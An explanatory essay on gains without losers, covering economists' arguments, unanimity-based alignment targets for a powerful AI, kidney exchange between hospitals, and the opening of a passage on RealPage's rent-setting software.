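# Coordination failures and shared knowledge as sources of gains without losers

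## What a gain without losers is, and why such gains seem scarce

A Pareto improvement, or gain without losers, is a change that leaves at least one person better off and no one worse off, judged by each person's own preferences. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). Economists consider it their least controversial standard for comparing two states of a society. If some people prefer the second state and nobody prefers the first, it is hard to see what could be wrong with moving to the second. Economists call a situation Pareto optimal when no such improvement is possible.

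The corresponding procedure is a unanimity rule, which allows a change only if nobody affected objects to it. The standard and the procedure usually give the same result, but not always. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi nevertheless treats them as identical in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991). A unanimity rule can allow a change that has losers if they don't notice their losses and so don't object. It can also block a change that would harm nobody, because someone misunderstands it or hopes to be paid to stop objecting.

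Much of the appeal of unanimity comes from doubt about values. Economists have long wanted to give advice without taking moral sides, and Pareto's standard was the most basic criterion they could offer on those terms. *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory* (2017) traces this wish to British empiricism and Viennese logical positivism. Someone today who thinks that no moral fact settles whose loss outweighs whose gain is in a similar position when asking what a powerful AI system should do. They cannot tell the AI to maximise total welfare, because that requires weighing one person's loss against another's gain, and on this view no weighting is the correct one. They could tell it to do only what everybody accepts, which requires no weighting. But a new road brings noise to somebody who had quiet, and a cure for a disease takes income from whoever sold the old treatment. When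 an action affects billions of people, at least one of them will almost certainly object, so an AI that followed this rule would seem able to do very little.

The AI safety researcher who writes as davidad argues in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) that anyone planning to use AI to transform the world has an ethical duty to propose something as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". This is also practical, he argues, because engineers and governments have to be able to work together without hiding their goals from one another. He might want the qualifier "as close as possible" because of the arithmetic.

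### How quickly the odds fall

If a change affects n people, and each has an independent chance p of ending up worse off, the probability that no one loses is (1 − p)^n. The expected number of losers is n × p.

| People affected | Risk to each | Chance that nobody loses | Expected losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 36.8% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.005% | 10 |
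| 8 billion | one in a million | practically zero | 8,000 |

"Practically zero" in the last row stands for a decimal point followed by more than 3,400 zeros. For even a 50% chance that no one in the world is harmed, the risk to each person would have to be about one in 11.5 billion, and few things people do are that safe.

The formula assumes that each person's risk of harm is independent of everyone else's, but harms are often linked. If the only danger is that a dam might break, the chance that nobody gets hurt is the chance that the dam holds, however many people live below it. The number of people a change affects, n, can also be small. When two neighbours swap garden tools, n is perhaps 2, and the chance that neither loses is very high.

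Whether a change has losers can depend on whether it is judged before the fact, by what people could expect from it, or after the fact, by how it turned out for them. Suppose a scheme pays every person on Earth one dollar but gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000. The risk costs each person a tenth of a cent on average, so nearly anyone would accept it for a dollar, and all eight billion people might. About 8,000 of them would then end up $999 poorer. The scheme is therefore a Pareto improvement before the fact but not after it.

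### If nobody would object, why has it not happened already?

Calabresi concluded that no gains without losers exist when changes are judged before the fact, although judging them that way seems to let many pass the test. If a change would help someone and hurt nobody, nobody would have a reason to oppose it, so people would have made it already. If they have not, someone must expect to lose, rightly or wrongly, and the change fails the test. On this argument, every society is always at a Pareto optimum, however bad its laws are and however unequally wealth and power are distributed.

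The natural reply points to transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, learning what they want, bargaining, and enforcing the agreement. For example, two people who would both gain from a deal may never meet. The economist Ronald Coase, on whose work Calabresi builds, argued that without such costs people would bargain their way to an efficient result from any starting point. The costs do exist, so on this view gains must be going uncollected.

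Calabresi accepts that failures of knowledge, organisation and compensation keep people from arrangements that would suit them all, but he denies that those arrangements are available. He treats transaction costs, such as the difficulty of getting ten thousand people to agree, like friction in an engine. Both limit what people can do today. It would be odd to call an engine inefficient by comparison with a frictionless one that nobody knows how to build. An easier way of reaching agreement would be an invention, just as a better engine would.

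On his account, asking the government to step in or to pass laws that make bargaining cheaper doesn't help either. If nobody expected to lose from such a reform, legislators would have passed it long ago. If somebody does expect to lose, and the winners have no workable way to compensate them, the reform isn't a Pareto improvement either.

This argument is nearly true by definition. Calabresi counts even the delay between discovering a better arrangement and adopting it as a transaction cost, so no example of an uncollected gain could count against him. The argument therefore supports only a more modest claim, that every gain without losers takes effort, because somebody has to supply the missing knowledge or organisation. We can't infer from it how much effort that takes. If someone invents a way to match thousands of willing partners at almost no cost, then by Calabresi's own reasoning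 the limit of what is possible has moved, and the absence of available gains before the invention is poor evidence that there are none after it.

Economists who study information disagree with him more directly. Stiglitz (1998), in *The Private Uses of Public Interests*, restates his 1986 result with Greenwald that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, there is always some government intervention that could make everyone better off. The result already accounts for the costs of gathering information and setting up markets, so pointing to those costs does not refute it.

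Yet Joseph Stiglitz gave that lecture to explain why Pareto improvements often failed to be adopted. He had served on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, for a time as its chairman, and had expected that economists could get at least these changes through. In a later article, he observed that such reforms should have had overwhelming support in a democracy. One did succeed. The Council designed a standard pension plan that spared small firms most of the paperwork, and it became law so easily that Stiglitz wondered why nobody had done it before. He guessed that unions had been holding out for stricter fairness rules, which in practice discouraged employers from offering any pension at all. Calabresi's scheme covers this case, because it lists the refusal to give up a bargaining chip among the things that stop a change. But it is an odd sort of optimum in which workers go without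 pensions because of a demand made on their behalf, and a reader who starts out agreeing with Calabresi may reasonably conclude that he counts too many obstacles as limits on "what is feasible".

### Losses through prices

Even a change that nobody blocks can have losers. In *Everyone Gains*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that every change has them, because every change moves prices and price changes are always bad for someone. Economists call this effect a pecuniary externality. A plainer name is a price effect on others, meaning a loss or gain that reaches people outside a deal because the deal changes prices or demand. The internet was good overall but hurt travel agents, and the Industrial Revolution hurt traditional craftsmen. Charging drivers to use busy roads would hurt people who are short of money and don't mind sitting in traffic.

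Textbook economics usually sets these price effects aside because they cancel out across society as a whole. If the price of bread falls by a dollar, the baker loses on each loaf exactly what the customer saves. Under a unanimity rule, however, the customer's saving doesn't offset the baker's loss, and the baker can veto the change.

Caplan considers his colleagues' defenses of the claim that everyone gains. The appeal to the long run fails because some early losers will die before then, and not all of them have children who will live to see it. The defense that everyone gains in expectation fails because real changes have highly predictable losers as well as unlucky ones. Making the claim about general rules instead of single policies has the same problem as the appeal to the long run. Many economists settle instead for a potential Pareto improvement (the Kaldor-Hicks test), a change whose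 winners could compensate its losers and still be ahead, whether or not they do. Someone who refuses to weigh one person's loss against another's gain cannot use this test.

In a comment on Caplan's essay, a reader objected that nobody means "everyone" literally. That seems fair as a point about how economists talk, but under a rule that gives each person a veto, "everyone" has to be literal.

The weaker step in Caplan's argument is the inference that someone who faces a worse price is worse off overall. A baker who pays more for flour because a new railway has raised demand for it may gain far more from the customers the railway brings to town. Caplan's examples all concern changes big enough to remake an industry, and it is hard to doubt that some people lose on balance from those. But his claim covers every change, including a swap of garden tools, where the only loss is a sale that the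 hardware shop might otherwise have made. Strictly speaking that is still a loss, but the price argument is close to pedantry when applied to changes this small. Whether they count as gains without losers depends largely on how small a loss has to be before people stop calling it one.

### The person who wants someone else punished

A travel agent who loses business might accept something else in exchange, but some objectors would not. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines schemes for an AI that would act on behalf of all humanity. In one of them, every person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI will do on the understanding that a lottery settles the vote. This gives power to anyone who wants other people hurt, because the other delegates will concede a great deal to avoid even a small chance that such a person's wish prevails.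 The worse the threatened harm, the more they will concede.

An obvious repair is to let the delegates consider only Pareto improvements, which would rule out torture because it makes the victim worse off. Cederborg replies that this would rule out every other option too, leaving the delegates nothing to vote on. In a large group, he argues, anything a powerful AI might do, including doing nothing, makes things worse for someone.

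A comment on davidad's list explains how the list could end up with nothing on it. Suppose some people believe that heretics deserve to suffer. Relieving one heretic's excruciating pain, without affecting anyone else, would make the world worse by those people's preferences, so it would not be a Pareto improvement. Two such people are enough to rule out every improvement in anyone's life, if everyone on Earth is a heretic to at least one of them.

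In reply, davidad said that the winner of the lottery could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence. This protects the heretics, since nobody could make their lives worse than they would have been without the AI. But it doesn't address the problem of the fanatic who sincerely prefers a world with no AI to one in which an AI leaves heretics unpunished.

One participant in the online discussion of Cederborg's argument thought the others could compensate the fanatic enough to win his agreement, and gave a toy example. A button will produce twenty cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic. The fanatic gains one unit of satisfaction from each cake he receives and loses one for each cake a heretic receives. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 units and each heretic gains one. The division is unfair, but everybody prefers it to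 no cake. Malice rules out some Pareto improvements, but it rules out all of them only if it outweighs anything the others can offer. The same participant pointed out that fanatics and heretics trade with each other in ordinary life.

Cederborg answered that the average fanatic doesn't matter, because a single person who would not trade their principles for anything is enough to leave the set empty. The dispute is really about this point, and the numbers alone favor him. If one person in a billion held such a view, the chance of finding none among eight billion would be about 0.03%. His opponent gave only a 20% probability to such people leaving the set empty, partly in the hope that they would change their views if they were fully informed and reflected on them. That hope is difficult to assess, since these people would presumably say they have already reflected.

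The case is also extreme because it concerns an AI with power over everyone's future. A fanatic on another continent has probably never heard of the two neighbours and their garden tools. If he had, and one of them were a heretic, he would object to their swap too. The unanimity rule, as stated, does not specify whether his disapproval makes him a person "affected" by the swap.

### Where an optimist would look

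The optimistic reply is that, although most changes have losers, some kinds of harm benefit nobody. Rivals wear each other down and end up where they started. People turn down things they would like because they have a false idea of them, or of each other. People also go without knowledge that all of them could use at once if just one person worked it out. Removing such harms should leave nobody worse off. Calabresi's own rough list of barriers to a better life covers all three kinds, as failures of organisation, failures to convince people of their own interests, and gaps in knowledge and technology.

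Self-defeating rivalry is a kind of coordination failure, a situation in which each party acts sensibly alone and all end up worse off than they could have been together. In the mildest cases each party would gladly cooperate if it were sure that the others would. The hardest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In the story behind the name, a jailer questions two prisoners separately and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. The sentences might be these:

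| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner stays silent** | 1 year each | First serves 10 years, second goes free |
| **First prisoner confesses** | First goes free, second serves 10 years | 5 years each |

The first prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the second does. If the second stays silent, the first goes free by confessing instead of serving one year. If the second confesses, the first serves five years by confessing instead of ten. The second prisoner faces the same choice, so both confess and serve five years. Both would prefer to move from the bottom right corner of the table to the top left, where both stay silent and each serves one year, four years less than before. Promising each other silence is not enough, because each still does better by breaking the promise, so they need a way to enforce it.

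Calabresi says of the prisoner's dilemma that the means of enforcing cooperation are either too expensive or harmful to someone else, namely the jailer. The payoff table covers only the two prisoners. It leaves out the jailer and the victims of the crime, who may be glad that the prisoners fail to cooperate. Similarly, competing shops would each do better if they all stopped cutting prices, but their customers would pay more. Ending a rivalry is a gain without losers only if nobody outside the rivalry benefited from it. Two countries that build missiles against each other and end up no safer are a more promising case, though ending their arms race could still hurt the people who make the missiles.

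Misunderstandings look easier to fix, because they require only information. When Stiglitz was in government, the Council wanted the Treasury to issue bonds whose payments rise with inflation, to give savers a safe way to protect their retirement. Critics feared that inflation would then push up the government's interest bill. Stiglitz thought some of them never understood that inflation also pushes up tax receipts, so the bonds would make the government's position less risky. Bond traders advised against the plan because people in Britain had bought such bonds and held on to them, which earned the traders no commissions. The first American issue, in January 1997, was a great success. By Stiglitz's account, very few people stood to lose from the bonds, and much of the resistance came from a mistake.

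Some people benefit from others' ignorance and would not want it corrected. Private information is what one party to a bargain knows and the other does not, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. Suppose a seller would take $80 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $100. Any price in between would leave both better off. But the seller may overestimate the buyer's wealth and hold out for $110, in which case the sale falls through and both are worse off. If each knew the other's limit, they would almost certainly agree that a deal was worth making. Yet neither wants to reveal a limit first, because whoever does will probably get a worse price. Secrecy sometimes prevents a deal, but the rest of the time the person who keeps a limit secret makes money by doing so and would lose if it came out.

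Knowledge that anyone can use comes closest to being a source of gains without losers. Unlike a loaf of bread, a theorem is non-rival, which means one person can use it without leaving less for others. Its proof does not wear out, and a billion people can rely on it as easily as one.

Calabresi's largest concession is that discoveries, forced changes or plain luck can leave everyone better off in retrospect, and that innovations in knowledge, organisation and science could, at least in theory, do the same. He then qualifies this by saying that innovation sometimes makes all better off, "though often all are not". The steam engine produced accident victims of every kind, and if manna fell from heaven, farmers would find it hard to sell their crops. A good is non-rival if its users do not get in each other's way, but people who made their living from the older, scarcer thing can still lose.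 Calabresi adds that research has to be paid for. If the money comes from taxes, unwilling taxpayers lose. If it comes from donors, it is no longer available for other research, and the people whom that research would have helped lose.

That last step goes rather far. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives to one charity injures the beneficiaries of all the others. More importantly, "sometimes" and "often" are too vague to show how common such gains are. Calabresi and Caplan both argue from well-chosen examples, and an optimist could choose different ones. We have to look at individual cases to find out how common and how large the gains are.

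### Four questions to ask of any case

Whether a particular change has losers depends on some choices that people often make without noticing.

Whether a change is a gain without losers depends on who is counted. The two prisoners both gain if they stay silent, but the jailer loses. Some losers are harder to identify. Caplan observes that if New York ended rent control, one group of losers would be the people who would otherwise have moved there and found a controlled apartment. Some of them would now never think of moving. Nobody could list these people, and they would not object, because they would not know they had lost anything. A unanimity rule that relies on asking people would therefore miss them.

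Whether anyone loses from a change depends on the baseline, which is the situation the change is compared with. Stiglitz saw a plan fail over the choice of baseline. Public dams in the United States were selling electricity at about the cost of producing it, far below the market price, and often lacked the money to expand. The Council proposed to let private firms bid for the right to add capacity and sell the extra power at market prices. Existing customers would keep getting the same amount of cheap power, so nobody would lose compared with the present. But some customers expected the government to expand the cheap supply one day, and compared with that future, they would lose. They also feared that the plan would draw attention to their subsidy, and no administration could bind its successors to keep it. Leaving things as they are isn't neutral either, because, as Calabresi notes, a decision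 to do nothing also has winners and losers. The choice of baseline also explains why Cederborg can say that an AI's inaction makes someone worse off, while on davidad's baseline, a world without superintelligence, an AI that does nothing takes nothing from anyone.

A change can look like a gain without losers on the day people agree to it and quite different a year later, so a claim that no one loses should specify when the change is judged. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses may be sorry and still buy another next week, while someone who misread the terms of a contract would not sign it again. Calabresi separates these two kinds of regret and adds the reverse case of a person whom others forced into something and who is now glad of it. He admits that regret is a difficulty even for changes that everyone truly agreed to.

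Calabresi uses "worse off" in the widest possible sense. If I would rather you did not get rich, because I think you do not deserve it or because I envy you, then your getting rich makes me worse off. Envy matters most for positional goods, whose value to their holder depends on how much others have, such as rank or one of a fixed number of posts. Many more changes would pass the test if only money counted. Counting well-being but ignoring moral disapproval would remove the fanatic's veto. davidad asks for improvement both by people's own standards and from an impersonal view of their well-being, and the first requirement still lets a fanatic block a change. Excluding any of these preferences is itself a value judgment on which people are not unanimous. Someone who adopted the unanimity rule to avoid ranking one person's concerns above another's needs a reason to exclude the fanatic's wish,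 and the fanatic will not accept that reason.

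## Kidney exchange between hospitals

In kidney exchange, people who need a kidney transplant swap willing donors with one another. It is probably the best example for someone optimistic about finding gains without losers. A transplant roughly doubles the life expectancy of someone whose kidneys have failed, and it costs less than dialysis, in which a machine cleans the patient's blood. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) uses an estimate of $1.1 million for the value of each transplant, most of it from extra years of healthy life. Because nearly every country forbids paying for a kidney, there is also no market price for a swap to affect.

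Many patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend willing to give one, but the patient's body would reject it because of blood type or tissue type. Type A blood carries one marker (an antigen), type B carries another, type AB carries both and type O carries neither. A patient's body attacks a kidney with an antigen that their own blood lacks, so a type O kidney suits any blood type, but a type O patient can take only a type O kidney. Some patients also have antibodies against the tissue of most other people, and for the worst affected, more than nine in ten donors are unsuitable.

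### Swapping donors

Suppose that Ruth needs a kidney and has type A blood, while her husband has type B. In another town, Tom also needs a kidney and has type B blood, while his sister has type A. Neither donor can help their own patient. If Ruth's husband gives a kidney to Tom and Tom's sister gives one to Ruth, both patients get a transplant, and each donor gives up one kidney, as they were already willing to do.

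Surgeons call this a cycle, and it can include a third pair. All the operations take place at the same time, because if Ruth's husband gave his kidney on Monday and Tom's sister changed her mind on Tuesday, Ruth would have lost her only donor. Three pairs already need six operations at once, so longer cycles are rare.

A chain avoids this problem. It starts with an altruistic donor, who offers a kidney to a stranger. The first patient's own donor then gives to the next patient, and so on, until the last donor gives to somebody on the waiting list who has no donor. Every patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one, so if a donor backs out, the next pair is no worse off than before. At the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange, Agarwal and colleagues found that most chains involved four or five transplants. Chains had come to account for about 90% of transplants.

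Ruth and Tom still have to find each other. In 2004, the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a general method for finding exchanges, adapted from a procedure for trading houses. Each patient points to the donor whose kidney would suit them best. The trail from a patient to that donor, then to the donor's own patient, and so on, must eventually return to a patient already on it, which closes a circle. The patients in the circle get the kidneys they pointed to and leave, and the others point again. Patients can always point to their own donor, so nobody ends up with a kidney they like less than their own donor's.

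*Pairwise Kidney Exchange* (Roth and colleagues, 2005) reports that New England transplant surgeons preferred to start with simpler swaps between two pairs, and regarded all compatible kidneys as equally good. The task is then to arrange as many swaps as possible, but a poor choice of swap can reduce the total. Suppose pair 1 can swap only with pair 2, pair 4 can swap only with pair 3, and pairs 2 and 3 can also swap with each other. Matching 2 with 3 gives two transplants and leaves 1 and 4 with nobody to swap with. Matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives four transplants.

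The National Kidney Registry runs a larger version of this calculation every day. Its software chooses the set of compatible transplants with the highest total weight, under these conditions:

- No donor gives more than one kidney and no patient receives more than one.
- A donor who came with a patient gives only if that patient also gets a kidney.
- No cycle has more than three pairs.

The weights mostly break ties, so that hard-to-match patients get a kidney when one suits them and easier ones stay available for later.

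### Why hospitals keep their easy pairs

The software can only match the pairs that hospitals send in. An A–O pair is a type A patient with a type O donor. Their blood types are compatible, so they need an exchange only because of a tissue mismatch. O–A pairs, with a type O patient and a type A donor, are much more common because the donor's blood type alone rules out a direct donation.

Suppose a hospital has two A–O pairs, and two O–A pairs are waiting elsewhere. The hospital can swap the donors of its own two pairs, or send both to the national pool, where each swaps with an O–A pair.

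| | Swap inside the hospital | Swaps through the national pool |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's two type A patients | 2 transplants | 2 transplants |
| Two type O patients elsewhere | 0 transplants | 2 transplants |
| **Total** | **2** | **4** |

The internal swap gives type O kidneys to type A patients, who could have taken type A kidneys. In a large pool with only these two blood types, and with more O–A than A–O pairs, the number of possible transplants is

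2 × (A–O pairs) + 1 × (A–A and O–O pairs) + 0 × (O–A pairs).

One more A–O pair allows two more transplants, while one more O–A pair allows none because it only competes with the O–A pairs already waiting.

If the hospital sends both pairs to the registry, it cannot count on its own patients being among the four who receive transplants. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that such a pair has an 80% chance of a match there, so the hospital can expect 1.6 transplants for its own patients, compared with two if it keeps the pairs. A hospital that cares only about its own patients will therefore keep both pairs and send the registry the patients it cannot match itself. The situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, because patients as a whole do worse when every hospital reasons this way.

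The expense of taking part also discourages hospitals. A hospital receives between $100,000 and $160,000 for a transplant, and most of that covers its costs. Taking part in the registry meant paying about $10,000 a year plus about $4,000 per transplant, and doing a good deal of testing and paperwork. If a hospital values a transplant at $50,000 and submitting a pair costs it $10,000, that cost is a fifth of what a transplant is worth to the hospital. It is less than a hundredth of what a transplant is worth to society, if that value is $1.1 million.

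### How many transplants this costs

Agarwal and colleagues obtained anonymous records of every kidney transplant in the United States from January 2008 to early December 2014. They linked these to the records of the three national exchanges by blood type, sex, tissue type, date and place. About 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside the national exchanges.

Those hospitals used scarce type O kidneys wastefully. They gave 22.8% of them to patients of other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the registry. About half of the registry's transplants of this kind went to patients with so many antibodies that they might never have found another match, but almost none of the hospitals' did. If each needless use of a type O kidney prevents one other transplant, this mistake alone prevented about 250 transplants over the period.

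To estimate the whole loss, the economists simulated the registry day by day, with pairs arriving, the software proposing matches, some proposals falling through, and some patients dying or leaving. They then varied the size of the pool. At its actual size, the registry produced 0.51 transplants per donor. A pool twice as large would have produced only slightly more, 0.547, but small pools did much worse. The median hospital, with about nine donors a year, produced 0.16 transplants per donor. At the registry's rate, it would have had about three more transplants a year. Across all 164 hospitals, the gap was about 500 transplants a year, when the whole country was doing about 800 exchange transplants.

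This figure depends on a guess about which pairs hospitals could have matched, because the records show only the transplants they performed. Agarwal and colleagues assumed that each hospital's pool resembled the registry's and estimated its number of donors from its transplants. Other assumptions about the mix of pairs gave between about 430 and 645 lost transplants. They regard 240 as a cautious estimate, since that is roughly the loss from hospitals that did not use the registry. An even stricter calculation gives 144, which would still be a large loss from poor organisation, though the calculation treats many swaps made inside hospitals as if a national exchange had arranged them.

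### Paying hospitals in transplants

The registry's rules rewarded a hospital with a chance of a match for each pair it sent, however much or little the pair helped others. The estimates show how far apart those two things were:

| What the hospital submits | Chance of a match | Extra transplants made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic type O donor | 93% | 1.74 |
| Easy pair such as A–O, patient with few antibodies | 80% | 1.34 |
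| Hard pair such as O–A, patient with few antibodies | 36% | 0.05 |

Agarwal and colleagues propose a points system to bring them together. When the exchange uses a pair that a hospital submitted, the hospital earns points in proportion to the extra transplants such pairs make possible. It spends one point whenever one of its own patients gets a kidney. Using the figures above, an easy pair would earn about 1.7 points (1.34 ÷ 0.80) and leave the hospital 0.7 ahead after its own patient's transplant. A hard pair would earn about 0.1 and leave it 0.9 behind. The exchange would keep each hospital's balance above some minimum by choosing whose hard-to-match patients to help. It would award points at transplant rather than registration, so that hospitals could not earn them by registering people who never meant to take part.

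Points would not make up for the fees and paperwork. The economists estimate that bad rewards alone prevent 55 to 120 transplants a year under a broad range of assumptions, well short of 240. They therefore also want Medicare and private insurers to pay hospitals' costs of taking part.

This system benefits the hospital but may leave one of its patients worse off. If the registry finds a kidney for only one of the two type A patients who could have swapped donors at their own hospital, the other loses a transplant that was available, and the hospital's points help a different patient. An earlier proposal by Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth would prevent this by allowing only exchanges in which every patient whom a hospital could have matched alone still gets a kidney. Agarwal and colleagues think this rule could be inefficient in practice, because patients and donors arrive over time. But for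 someone who insists on a gain without losers, the guarantee is worth some lost transplants.

Governments could instead forbid internal swaps, but whether this helps patients depends on how much it costs a hospital to submit a pair to the national pool. Suppose a hospital can match 30% of its pairs alone, the pool can match half, and the hospital values each transplant at $50,000. If submitting a pair costs the hospital between $10,000 and $25,000, a ban makes it use the pool, and more of its patients get kidneys. If submitting costs more than $25,000, the hospital stops doing exchanges, and the patients it would have matched internally lose those transplants.

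The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada require hospitals to use a single national exchange. The British exchange produced 97 transplants in 2023–24, from 17 two-way and 21 three-way swaps, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Activity*. The agency's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation 2024/25* shows that 48% of registered patients had received a transplant, so a single pool evidently still leaves many patients without a match.

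### Exchange since 2014

Kidney exchange in the United States has grown since those data ended. In the official *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Lentine, Smith and colleagues count 6,419 transplants from living donors in 2024. Exchanges accounted for 23.4% of these, or about 1,500, nearly twice the number in 2014. The National Kidney Registry claims 1,744 transplants that year, more than the official total for all exchanges, because it includes some donations that involve no swap. The registry's growth suggests that the market is less fragmented than it was, so the estimate of 240 to 500 lost transplants may no longer hold.

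UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) reports that American surgeons transplanted 27,573 kidneys in 2025, 6,521 of them from living donors, and that more than 90,000 people were still waiting. Over 49,000 adults joined the list in 2024. Another 500 transplants a year would greatly benefit the 500 recipients but would help only about one new patient in a hundred.

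Recent reforms in the United States deal mainly with other parts of the system. In February 2026, a bill that would stop insurers from discriminating against living donors and confirm donors' right to leave from work reached a Senate committee (National Kidney Foundation, *Living Donor Protection Act Reaches Senate HELP Committee Markup in Historic Milestone*, 2026). It would reduce a burden that donors bear even when a swap goes perfectly. In October the health department published a national plan for kidney care. According to the law firm Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026), the plan favors payment incentives over new rules, and one federal scheme already ties hospitals' pay to how many transplants they do. Such payments make the fees for joining an exchange matter less. But if a hospital is paid only for transplants to its own patients, it still earns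 more from two certain transplants at home than from an expected 1.6 through the pool.

### Patients who have no donor

Most people outside the exchange gain from swaps or don't notice them. When Ruth and Tom get kidneys from living donors, they leave the waiting list for kidneys from deceased donors, and those behind them move up. But dialysis clinics lose two customers. In 2014 Medicare paid about $87,600 a year for a patient on dialysis and $32,600 for one with a transplant, so the clinics lose more than the hardware shop did from its missed sale. A strict unanimity rule would let the clinics object, though hardly anyone would keep a patient on dialysis to protect a clinic's income.

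In a variant called list exchange, a donor gives a kidney to someone on the waiting list, and the patient they wanted to help gets priority for a kidney from a deceased donor. The losers here are harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman with type O blood is 200th in the queue for type O kidneys, and her brother has type A blood. He gives his kidney to the first person in the type A queue, and everyone behind that person moves up. She receives the next type O kidney from a deceased donor, so the 199 people who were ahead of her must each wait for one more kidney to arrive. Those behind her lose nothing if she would have taken a type O kidney eventually, but they lose a place if she would have died first or found another donor.

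One such exchange delays the others only a little, but the delays add up because these pairs are typical. Type O donors can usually give directly to the person they want to help, so pairs seeking an exchange tend to have a type O patient and a donor of another type. In the registry data that Agarwal and colleagues used, 58.6% of the patients in pairs had type O blood, but only 31.9% of their donors did. List exchange therefore tends to replace type O kidneys available to the waiting list with kidneys of other types.

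Zenios, Woodle and Ross (2001), in *Primum Non Nocere* ("first, do no harm"), modelled the effect of list exchange in advance. They estimated how many pairs would take part and their blood types, then calculated average waits by race and blood type under several rules. In the model, list exchange shortened the average wait for the list as a whole, but type O patients waited longer when donors selected themselves and when officials allocated kidneys for efficiency. The harm disappeared when transplant teams gave preference to type O living donors and officials allocated deceased donors' kidneys by need. A later article, *Practical and ethical challenges to paired exchange programs*, reports that list exchange did lengthen waits for type O patients, who already had the longest waits, as the model had predicted.

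Patients with type O blood are still at a disadvantage. Lentine and colleagues report that they made up 53% of adults on the American kidney waiting list in 2024. They received kidneys from deceased donors at a rate of 19.4 per 100 patient-years of waiting, compared with 43.7 for patients with type AB.

A stricter safeguard would allow list exchange only when the living donor has the same blood type as the kidney the patient will receive. That would protect the type O queue but exclude most of the pairs who want to take part. Exchanges can also bring in type O kidneys by recruiting compatible pairs, such as a type A patient whose type O donor could give to them directly but who hopes for a better match. The National Kidney Registry (2024) credits these pairs with cutting the median wait of type O patients in its own pool from 3.4 months to 2.5. But the benefit goes mainly to type O patients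 who have a donor to swap, while list exchange harms those who have none.

Chains may also harm the same people, though less obviously. An altruistic donor with type O blood could give directly to a type O patient on the waiting list. In a chain, that kidney goes to a patient who has a donor, and the waiting list gets the last kidney in the chain, which is often of another type. Of the patients without donors whom hospitals had registered to receive these last kidneys, 51% had type A blood and only 14% had type O. Agarwal and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and it holds only if the altruistic donor would have come forward without the chain.

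### Is a longer wait a loss?

No patient owns a dead stranger's kidney or a fixed place in the queue. Officials sometimes change the rules. In January 2023 they adjusted the waiting times of patients whom a race-based test of kidney function had put at a disadvantage, which presumably moved other people back. If the baseline is what each patient has a right to, list exchange takes nothing from anyone. A defender could also judge the scheme from the position of healthy people who do not know whether they will ever need a kidney or what their blood type is. Most of them would probably accept the scheme in return for a shorter average wait.

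Neither defence succeeds, because whether someone loses depends on their preferences, not their rights. A type O patient on dialysis who has no donor of her own knows her blood type and would prefer that the scheme did not exist. Her complaint is also stronger than that of Stiglitz's electricity customers, because they compared his plan with an expansion of cheap power that they hoped for, while she only needs the present rules to continue. Waiting is dangerous, too: in 2024, 3,743 people left the American waiting list because they died and 4,901 because they had become too sick for a transplant.

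A longer expected wait is therefore a loss, so list exchange without safeguards has losers even though it shortens the average wait. Measured against the same baseline, the swap between Ruth and Tom harms nobody on the list, since both would otherwise still be on it.

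## Rent-setting software that coordinates landlords

Calabresi noted that when the two prisoners stay silent, the jailer loses. That loss is easy to overlook because most people who hear the story side with the prisoners. Landlords are a better test because the outsiders who pay for their cooperation are their tenants.

Suppose a landlord owns 100 flats and competes with similar buildings nearby. These figures are invented:

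| The landlord charges | Its rivals charge | Flats let | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| $1,070 | $1,000 | 85 | $90,950 |
| $1,070 | $1,070 | 97 | $103,790 |
| $1,060 | $1,070 | 100 | $106,000 |

A landlord who raises the rent alone loses money. If all of them raise it together, each earns $3,790 more. But each could then earn even more by charging slightly less than the others and filling its last three flats. Once one landlord does that, the others follow, and rents fall back to $1,000. Like the prisoners, the landlords need something that holds them all to the agreement.

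If they find it, the 97 remaining tenants together pay $6,790 more every month, and three households go without a flat. The tenants lose more than the landlord gains because three flats are empty and earn no rent. Even if the landlord gave the 97 tenants its whole gain, they would still be $3,000 a month short. Unless empty flats save the landlord a great deal in upkeep, the higher rent is not even a potential Pareto improvement.

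### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software to landlords and property managers. Its pricing programs are YieldStar, a successor called AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from its main competitor in 2017. Landlords use them for nearly one in four American rental homes in buildings with at least five units, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024).

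The amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) describes the data that users of YieldStar and AIRM pooled. Every night they supplied the rent each tenant paid after discounts, each lease's length and status, and each flat's layout and amenities. They also reported how many people had visited or applied. The programs also used renewal offers and upcoming vacancies, and RealPage gathered more data from its other products and from thousands of phone calls a month. A prospective tenant can see advertised rents, but not that a building has a dozen leases ending in March and that its landlord has been giving new tenants a free month.

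RealPage has never published its exact formula. In outline, the software forecast supply and demand for each building, estimated how strongly demand reacted to price, and suggested a rent for each floor plan. It then adjusted that rent for individual flats, partly using competitors' future occupancy.

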